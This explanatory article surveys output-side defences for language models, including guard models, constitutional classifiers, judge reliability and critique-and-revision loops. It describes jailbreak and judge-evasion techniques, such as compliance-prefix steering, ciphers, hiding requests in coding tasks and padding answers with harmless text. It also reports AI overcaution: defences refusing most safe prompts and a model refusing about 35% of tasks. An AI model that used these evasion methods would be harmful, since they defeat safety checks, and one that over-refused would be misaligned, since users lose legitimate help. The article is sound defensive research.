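# Defending language models by revising their outputs, including test-time preference optimisation

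## What is an output post-processing defence, and what does it protect against?

An output post-processing defence checks a language model's draft answer before the user sees it, then releases it, blocks it, replaces it with another draft or rewrites it. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Developers add such defences because language models still produce some harmful text after safety training, most often when someone writes a prompt to elicit it. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe post-processing as the final line of defence in a chain that begins with the training data.

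### How a model answers, and how a jailbreak gets past its training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

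$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy model, the usual name for the model that writes the answers. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. No step in the loop checks the finished answer. Many recent models first write out some reasoning, which may cover safety, but the same loop produces that reasoning.

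Safety training changes a model's weights to make a refusal or a careful answer much more likely after a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt built to undo that effect. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey that organises a field), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who takes a harmful request $x$ that the model would normally refuse, transforms it, and sends the result. The attack succeeds if a judge, meaning any model or rule that scores or classifies an answer, determines that the answer fulfils $x$. The judge compares the answer with $x$ rather than the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

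Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same abbreviation in its title, attribute the gap that training leaves to two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues had identified earlier. The first is that a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can exploit this conflict, for example by steering the model to begin its answer with "sure", which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. The second is that a model can often understand a cipher, or a language such as Zulu, in which it had little practice at refusing. Models also get little such practice in long conversations because, as Xu and colleagues note, most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges.

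The same survey tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from a public test set called HarmBench. On average, the attacks succeeded 61.9% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The variation between attacks on a single model is more informative. On o1-mini, an attack that searches for an effective prompt token by token never succeeded, while one that hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, such as completing a piece of code, succeeded 68.5% of the time.

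An attacker can also succeed by sending the same prompt many times. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, provided the tries are independent.

### The defence as a function

The policy model drafts $y$ from the prompt $x$. The defence is a function $P$ that takes both and returns the text that the user will see:

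$$y' = P(x, y)$$

Ideally $P$ returns $y$ unchanged whenever the draft is harmless. When it intervenes, it can do one of three things, which differ a good deal in what the user receives. The request "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?" is borderline because it could come from a parent who has just found an open packet or from someone who is thinking of self-harm. Suppose the draft is just a number.

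*Blocking* replaces the whole draft with a fixed text. Wang and colleagues describe it as an assessment that returns "allow" or "block"; if it returns "block", the system replaces the answer with a safe one such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". The person at risk then gets no number, and the parent loses time without getting any help.

*Selecting* means generating several drafts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the same prompt and returning the one that a judge scores highest. For the paracetamol question, the drafts might include the bare number, a refusal, and an answer that tells the reader to call a poison centre at once if anyone has taken more than the packet allows, even if they feel well. A good judge would pick the last. But selection can only return what the policy model has already written. If each draft is harmful with probability $q$, independently of the others, then all $N$ are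 harmful with probability $q^N$. With four drafts and $q = 0.3$, that is under 1%. If a strong jailbreak raises $q$ to 0.95, it is 81%, and in those cases even a perfect judge has no acceptable draft to choose.

*Rewriting* produces new text from the prompt and the draft. The defence could remove the bare number, keep whatever the draft said about the packet's limit and add the advice about the poison centre, even though no draft contained it. Rewriting is therefore the most flexible operation, but it also has the most ways to go wrong, since a rewriting model can make a correct answer incorrect. Xu and colleagues found that Aligner, a separately trained model that corrects answers, sometimes distorted responses that had been right.

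Real systems combine these operations. A system may rewrite only the drafts that a judge has flagged, or block the response when no draft passes. In test-time preference optimisation, a model samples several answers, then critiques and rewrites them over repeated rounds, guided by scores from a judge trained on human preferences. In every combination, the result depends on the judge, which sometimes passes harmful answers and sometimes flags harmless ones.

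### Where output defences sit among the others

Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Their category for output defences, "post-filter", covers filtering, revising and blocking.

| Stage | What the defence acts on | Example | Needs the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | The user's prompt, before the policy model receives it | Rejecting prompts that a language model rates as very improbable text | No |
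| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every prompt | Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to answer responsibly | No |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Safe RLHF, which trains on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm | Yes |
| Intra-process | The choice of tokens, or the model's internal activity, during generation | SafeDecoding, which shifts probabilities towards safe continuations | Yes |
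| Post-filter | The finished draft | Aligner, which rewrites it | Usually no |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Llama Guard, a guard model (a judge trained to label text as safe or unsafe), can read prompts, answers or both. Xu and colleagues list it as a pre-filter, while Wang and colleagues list it under both headings. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, scrambles some characters in each, collects a draft answer for every copy and takes a vote on whether the drafts look like successful jailbreaks. The theory is that a finely tuned attack should stop working when its wording changes. Both surveys count SmoothLLM as an output defence, although it also alters the prompt. Terms vary too. Kumar and Mishra use "pre-processing" to mean cleaning the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean screening prompts.

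### What an output defence can inspect, and what it needs

An input filter has to predict from the prompt alone what the policy model will write. Attackers exploit this. DrAttack, for instance, breaks a harmful request into fragments that look innocent individually and has the policy model put them together. By the time a draft exists, the model has combined the fragments, and the harmful content is usually there to read. Wang and colleagues point out that every jailbreak aims at a harmful output, so checking outputs can catch attacks that earlier stages missed, including types that nobody has yet described. The function $P$ takes the prompt as well as the draft because a draft such as "two every six hours" can't be judged without knowing the question.

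This advantage has limits, because an attacker can ask for the answer in code or spread it over several turns so that each piece looks harmless. Better information also doesn't guarantee better results. Xu and colleagues concluded from their tests that early detection is safer and more efficient than repair after generation. But Aligner was the only post-filter among the five defences they tested, so the finding tells us more about Aligner than about output defences in general.

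An output defence has to wait for the policy model's draft, whereas an input filter can stop a bad request before the model does any computation on it. Wang and colleagues measure the extra delay as the average response time with the safeguard minus the average without it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard added 0.82 seconds and Aligner added 29.68 seconds. Users notice the wait more than these figures suggest, because chat services normally show text as the model writes it, and a defence that needs the complete draft can't show any text until the draft is finished. A defence that releases text in pieces can stop an answer halfway, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

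An output defence also requires control of the deployment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, state the usual assumption that the defender has full control over the environment in which the model runs. A company that serves a model through its own website meets that condition. So does a firm that builds a product on another company's model, since it can process the answers without access to the weights. The condition fails for open weights, which anyone can download. A person who runs such a model on their own machine can call $\pi$ directly and leave out $P$, so only defences built into the weights still apply.

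### Measuring harm, and what the measure leaves out

To compare defences, researchers run them on fixed sets of prompts and count. The *harm rate* is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful. If $J(x_i, y'_i)$ equals 1 when the judge labels the answer to prompt $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ prompts

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y'_i)$$

The *attack success rate* is the same quantity on prompts that an attacker has written or modified. Authors often report the relative reduction in this rate instead. Xu and colleagues define the defence success rate as $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. This figure does not show the starting rate, so a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both score one half.

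Two further measures concern ordinary users. *Nominal performance* is the quality of answers to ordinary requests with the defence switched on, such as accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Any loss is usually reported as the defended score minus the undefended score. *Over-refusal* is the full or partial refusal of a request that is safe to answer. Test sets for over-refusal collect harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

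The measured over-refusal rate depends on how refusals are detected. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares only the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusal phrases and counts a refusal when the similarity passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Phrase matching will tend to miss an answer that starts helpfully and then withholds the one thing the user needed, so over-refusal rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly.

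A defence that ignores its inputs and always returns "I cannot help with that" is useless, yet it has a harm rate of zero, an attack success rate of zero against every attack, and a defence success rate of 1. It would therefore come first, or tie for first, in any ranking by harm rate alone. Xu and colleagues warn that a trivial defence of this type, whose outputs look safe but are uninformative, can appear robust. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed, 20 evaluated jailbreak attacks only by success rate.

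Published methods come closer to this extreme than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven defences on six small open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The table compares three of their results for that model with the refuse-everything baseline, whose values follow from its definition. Self-Defend and Intention Analysis are input-side defences that have a model examine the user's intention before it answers. The safe and unsafe prompts come from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, and the mathematics questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

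| Defence on Mistral-7B | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe prompts fully refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 55% |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 55% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 1% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 1% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Self-Defend does very well in the first column, but the second shows that it does so largely by refusing requests. A low over-refusal rate does not guarantee that a defence preserves nominal performance, however. Intention Analysis fully refuses few safe prompts, yet the model loses nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics. Refusals probably do not explain that loss. The model may have reasoned badly, or it may have presented its answers in a form that the scoring rejected, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

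A partial remedy is to split harmless answers into refusals and safe answers that respond to the request. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, does this. GPT-5 had a higher share of non-harmful outputs than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful outputs were refusals.

One defence is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the choice depends on how many requests are harmful and how bad the harmful answers would be. If a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful, a defence that wrongly refuses 1% of the safe requests will refuse 9,990 of them and prevent at most 1,000 harmful answers. That may well be worthwhile if those answers would be instructions that could kill many people, but not if they would be rude jokes.

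## How does a system judge a finished answer, and how often is it wrong?

Before a defence can block or rewrite a draft, a judge has to pick out the drafts that need it. Most judges turn the prompt $x$ and the draft $y$ into a score $s(x, y)$, and the system flags the draft when the score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag } y \text{ if } s(x, y) > \tau$$

A judge can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful answers that it passes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If higher scores mean more harm, raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite, whereas a better judge can reduce both.

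### Four kinds of judge

| Kind of judge | Input | Output | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model examining its own answer | The draft, inside a question about harm | Yes or no | None; the word that the model writes decides |
| Guard model | The conversation and a list of forbidden categories | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus the categories violated | A cut-off on the probability of "unsafe" |
| Cost or reward model | The prompt and the draft | One number | A cut-off chosen on labelled examples, or none if the system only ranks drafts |
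| General model with a rubric | The prompt, the draft and a list of points to look for | A count of points | A chosen share of the points |

Self-examination needs no extra training. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pasted each draft into a fixed prompt to check it for harmful content. A second copy of the policy model can do this check because it receives the draft without the jailbreak that produced it. But this copy can't judge a draft whose meaning depends on the question.

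Researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and flagged none of the benign ones. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own, but it flagged 9% of its own benign answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Putting the question before the text instead of after it raised these false-alarm rates to 42% and 80%, and the benign answers flagged included one on how to open a spreadsheet. These were fairly easy cases, because the researchers had picked out explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 by hand and could not get a search-based attack to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that in harder cases, where attackers appended disruptive strings of text, self-evaluation stayed accurate but Llama Guard did not. It also acknowledges that attacks on self-evaluation exist.

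A guard model, by contrast, needs labelled examples. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and held back the rest for testing. The guard model receives the conversation, a description of each forbidden category and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe. Llama Guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as the score, so operators can make the cut-off stricter or looser than the default. They can also change the categories. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and relabelled the example as safe, which taught the model to apply only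 the categories it was given. Later guard models include Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

A reward model works differently. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, and a cut-off that works for one prompt may fail for another. Reward models are therefore better suited to choosing between drafts than to deciding whether a single draft is acceptable. A cost model gives higher numbers to more harmful answers, and training it on safe and unsafe labels as well as on pairs gives its scale a usable boundary between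 safe and unsafe answers. Other numerical judges use a fixed scale. The judge from the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark scores answers from 0 to 1, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts anything above 0.5 as harmful.

General-purpose models that grade with a rubric are slower, and researchers use them mostly for evaluation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers had extracted useful detail or just a vague reply. For each forbidden question, they generated answers from a model without safety training and had a language model list the important points. A grader then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. The jailbreak counted as successful if that answer scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safety training.

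### Why most flags can be wrong

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it flags an answer, because harmful answers are rare in ordinary traffic. For example, if a service produces 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, a judge that flags 95% of the harmful answers and 2% of the benign ones will catch 95 harmful answers, miss 5 and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 benign answers. Only 4.5% of its 2,093 flags will be correct.

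If $b$ is the share of answers that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful answers caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct, called the *precision*, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

On a test set in which half the answers are harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98%. Researchers often use balanced sets like this, so estimating a judge's precision in a product requires finding its false-alarm rate and redoing the calculation with a realistic $b$.

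A blocking defence turns all 1,998 benign answers into refusals. A rewriting defence gives those users an answer, and a good rewriting model would leave a harmless draft almost untouched. A worse one might add pointless warnings, cut a detail that the user needed or introduce a mistake. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but one who gets a damaged answer may never find out that the draft was better. Rewriting also uses computation on 1,998 answers that needed no work. However, blocking reliably removes the 95 harmful answers that the judge caught, while rewriting may leave some of the harm in, and neither defence changes the 5 that the judge missed.

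For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures from real traffic. Sharma and colleagues at the company began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and answers for each item, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They used the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

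The output classifier scores the text so far after every token, estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer. The user can therefore read along while the model writes, but this depends on the software stopping at once. During testing, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, and one attacker's apparent success resulted from that error.

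The choice of threshold strongly affected ordinary users. The first prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. For a later version, the researchers chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under set limits. On one set of real multi-turn conversations, for instance, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most half a percentage point. This version reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and required 23.7% more compute.

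The long human test was thus run on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. The later version also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader constitution from the human test, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. The robustness figures also don't show how well the output classifier works alone. On a sample of prompts from the human test, the attack success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

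Attackers had exploited the fact that the output classifier judged the answer without the prompt. They instructed the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so the output looked harmless without the instruction. To address this, the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that assesses the output together with the conversation. This increased compute by half, so the system also added a first stage that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

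In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the policy model's internal activity:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is a long list of numbers that the policy model has already computed at token $t$, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The system smooths the scores across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. If the probe's score passes its threshold, the larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A firm that builds on another company's model usually can't copy this design, because the probe needs access to the model's internals.

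Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
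| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and convincing, but the differences in robustness between the last three rows rest on so few successes that they could easily be chance. In a month of scoring live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system finally flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were therefore flagged, which shows why a first stage can have a false-alarm rate that would be intolerable if it blocked answers itself.

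Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% and describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the first generation. In the paper, however, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused, including any that deserved refusal. The 87% drop is relative to the old figure of 0.38%, which the researchers measured on different traffic with different rules. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, refusals fell by about a third. Even so, a total refusal rate of 0.05% means at most about 50 false alarms in 100,000 queries, far fewer than the 1,998 in the example above.

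These classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most users never discuss. Cybersecurity is harder to classify because legitimate programming work looks much more like an attack. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to flag requests that were probably benign, with a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

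Flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which makes a false alarm less harmful. But these switches can be frequent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of long computer tasks in which evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Science questions were among those it flagged. False-positive rates still differed by topic as of September 2026, when biology was among the categories with the lowest rates, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

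### How judges fail on unfamiliar answers

Developers usually validate a judge on answers similar to those in its training data. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how judges perform when an answer's wording changes but its harmfulness does not. They ran four open safety judges on 100 human-labelled answers from a public dataset, half of them harmful. Another language model then rewrote each answer as a bullet list, a news report or a story. Human annotators labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same on every version.

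The researchers also edited the original answers directly, as a hostile model might. They added harmless text before and after the content and left any harmful part in place. The table gives their results for the story style and this edit.

| Judge | False alarms, original answers | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed, story style | Missed, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
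| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

The test used 50 harmful answers, so Llama Guard 3's change from 4% to 2% is a single answer, but other judges' miss rates changed far more. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, yet it missed every harmful answer once the researchers had added harmless text. The HarmBench classifier withstood that edit but was the most affected by the story style, and a much longer harmless addition at the end raised its miss rate to 94%. Accuracy on a standard test set is therefore a poor guide to which judge will best handle edited answers. Eiras and colleagues did not show that an attacker could reliably make a policy model produce such additions through the prompt alone, although they thought it likely for at least some models.

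*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges in conditions closer to real attacks, since its answers came from models under attack. The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, five attack methods and four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. People rated the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or above counted as harmful. The study compared the 6,642 ratings with the verdicts of four judges. Two of them, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, also appear in the table above.

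On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. A different threshold would not have helped much. When a judge called JailJudge scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that it gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one (the AUROC) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Guessing gives 0.5.

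This result suggests that once one judge has flagged an answer to an attack, a second judge of a similar kind adds little evidence about whether the flag is correct. It doesn't mean that Llama Guard 3 is wrong half the time in ordinary use, because the researchers, to save effort, only had people rate answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every answer in the balanced subset and get exactly 50% right, no matter how accurate it was on everything else. The selection also removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, and the result doesn't cover harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

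The first judge, StrongREJECT, also often flagged harmless answers. The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones among those it flagged, which would make about 78% of the flags mistaken, although the paper reverses the percentages. Such mistakes especially inflate the measured success rate of an attack that makes many attempts and stops at the first flagged answer. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

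Taking a vote among judges did not solve the problem. The researchers measured agreement with the formula

$$S = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. Four judges who all agree score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, and these judges tended to make the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues got a clear benefit from combining judges, probably because theirs were less alike. The verdicts of their probe and their text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the mixed pair let fewer attacks through.

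Judges of general quality, which systems use to pick the best of several drafts, can be manipulated too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test framework called RobustJudge and used it to run 15 attacks on such judges. Each attack altered a deliberately poor answer to win it a better verdict. On translation tasks, the most effective attack succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge scored answers individually, and 51.06% of the time when it chose between the poor answer and a good reference. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because an attack counted as successful if it raised the score by more than the change in actual quality, even if the answer still scored badly.

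In a smaller experiment, the judge ranked the manipulated answer first less often when it had more candidates to choose from. That is mildly encouraging for best-of-N, which selects one of N drafts, provided that the jailbreak has left at least one draft clean. Li and colleagues also tested eight ways of protecting the judge. The most protective, which breaks the text into unusual tokens, reduced the attack's success rate on translation to about 17%, but it preserved only 30% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest answers. Screening for manipulation with another language model left a success rate of 27% and accepted 67% of honest answers.

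### Why the defence and its evaluation need different judges

Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy model writes harmful drafts for 400 of 1,000 attack prompts. The defence's judge catches 90% of them, and the system blocks those. The other forty reach users, so the true harm rate is 4%. If the researchers use the same judge to evaluate the defence, they will measure a harm rate of zero, because every answer that reached users had already passed that judge. They would also measure zero if the judge missed half the harmful drafts. The gap between the measured and true rates can grow when a defence searches many drafts for the one its judge rates safest.

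Attackers can exploit an evaluation in the same way. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, payment depended on the rubric grader, and the most successful participants mainly exploited the grader instead of defeating the classifiers. Some rewrote the questions to be innocuous, and others elicited very long answers that gained points through length. None of the successful attacks used established jailbreaks with openly harmful intent. Because participants were targeting the same grader that scored the defence, the defence looked weaker than it was.

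Evaluation needs at least a separate judge, which should differ substantially from the first because similar judges often share errors. It also needs data that was not used to tune the defence. Cunningham and colleagues did not fully meet the data requirement when they compared pairs of classifiers, because they chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the test set. This probably made little difference to their best pair, for which equal weights did nearly as well.

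Human labels are the best check on both judges, but a simple random sample won't measure misses when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 5 of the 97,907 unflagged answers are harmful, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one. It is more practical to sample heavily from answers that scored just below the threshold, include some from the rest, and weight the results by how common each group is.

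## How can a model criticise and rewrite its own answer?

The simplest way to rewrite a flagged draft is to hand it back to the model that wrote it. *Critique and revision* means prompting a model to name the faults in an answer and then to rewrite it. It needs no extra training and no second model. Gallego (2025), in *MetaSC*, writes the procedure as three draws from the same policy model:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)$$

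The model first samples an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, then a critique $c$ after reading both, and finally a revision $y'$ after reading all three. It is given a fixed instruction when it writes the critique and the revision, for example to list the ways the answer is harmful. The weights never change, so any improvement comes from the extra text that the model reads.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, made the procedure well known. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (which the researchers made up). When asked to criticise this answer, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite it, the model advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk. The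 model can then criticise and rewrite the revision in another round. The researchers ran four rounds per prompt and picked the instruction for each round at random from the 16 "principles" that made up the constitution.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the score from a reward model trained to recognise harmlessness, but the score from one trained to recognise helpfulness fell as the revisions went on. When asked to revise without writing a critique first, small models produced more harmful revisions than they did with one, while large models did about as well either way. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. The critique may therefore work partly by making the model more cautious in general, and it isn't a reliable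 record of what was wrong with the draft.

### From training data to live answers

Bai and colleagues trained a model on these revisions so that it would give better answers straight away, instead of sending the revisions to users. If a defence does send each revision to the user, its operator can change the defence by editing an instruction, even without access to the weights. But this approach lacks several protections that training offers.

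One difference is that developers can filter a training set of revisions and test the trained model before release, whereas in a live defence an unchecked revision reaches a user immediately. A poor revision in a training set is also only one example among hundreds of thousands, but poor revisions can still do damage. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model, and improved its harmlessness measure by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, a deterioration that comes from training on its own flawed text. The paper recommends that a more capable model check and clean the revisions before training.

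Bai and colleagues also knew which prompts were meant to elicit harm. They revised only the answers to those prompts, and added unrevised answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the model helpful. A live defence receives both kinds of prompt mixed together. If it revises every answer, ordinary users get less helpful answers, as happened with repeated revision. It therefore needs a *gate*, a rule that sends only flagged answers to revision and leaves the rest unchanged.

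Finally, training requires generating the critiques and revisions only once, whereas a live defence must generate them every time it revises an answer. One round takes three generations instead of one, which also makes the user wait longer.

### A loop that runs until the answer passes

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, built a jailbreak defence of this kind, with a gate. It works as follows:

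1. The policy model drafts an answer with no defence in place.
2. A cost model scores how harmful the draft is. If the score is zero or lower, the system returns the draft unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the policy model reads the prompt and the draft and summarises anything harmful in one paragraph.
4. The policy model reads the prompt, the draft and this feedback, and writes a new answer. Its instructions are to start with a refusal, explain the risks and then offer a harmless alternative.
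5. The new answer goes back to step 2, and the loop repeats until an answer passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

Models with little safety training tended not to identify a problem in a harmful answer that did what the user asked. The researchers therefore worded the feedback instruction so that it presupposed harmful content, and added an opening phrase that committed the model to describing a problem.

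They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7b-chat had safety training, while Starling-LM-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta were trained mainly to be useful. The 619 jailbreak prompts included role-play, instructions to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, bans on words such as "cannot", and prompts found by automated search. The researchers ran each prompt several times, which gave 2,623 answers per model, and limited each answer to 128 tokens. The table shows the share of final answers that the cost model scored as harmful, with Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM for comparison.

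| Defence | Llama-2-7b-chat | Starling-7b | Zephyr-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 2.2% | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 10.4% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Critique and revision, 1 round | 0% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Same, with JSON formatting | 0% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Critique and revision, 10 rounds | not needed | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Same, with JSON formatting | not needed | 0.2% | 0.1% |

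Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. Zephyr's rate had fallen to 1.9% by the fourth round and fell only to 1.4% after six more.

Most failures occurred in step 4, because the model has to reread the original prompt to revise the answer. If that prompt tells the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", it may obey a second time. In the formatting variant, Kim and colleagues addressed this by putting the prompt and the draft into labelled fields in JSON, a common data format, so that the model would treat them as material to edit. They took the idea from jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside a translation or coding task. With JSON formatting, one round worked about as well on Zephyr as four rounds without it.

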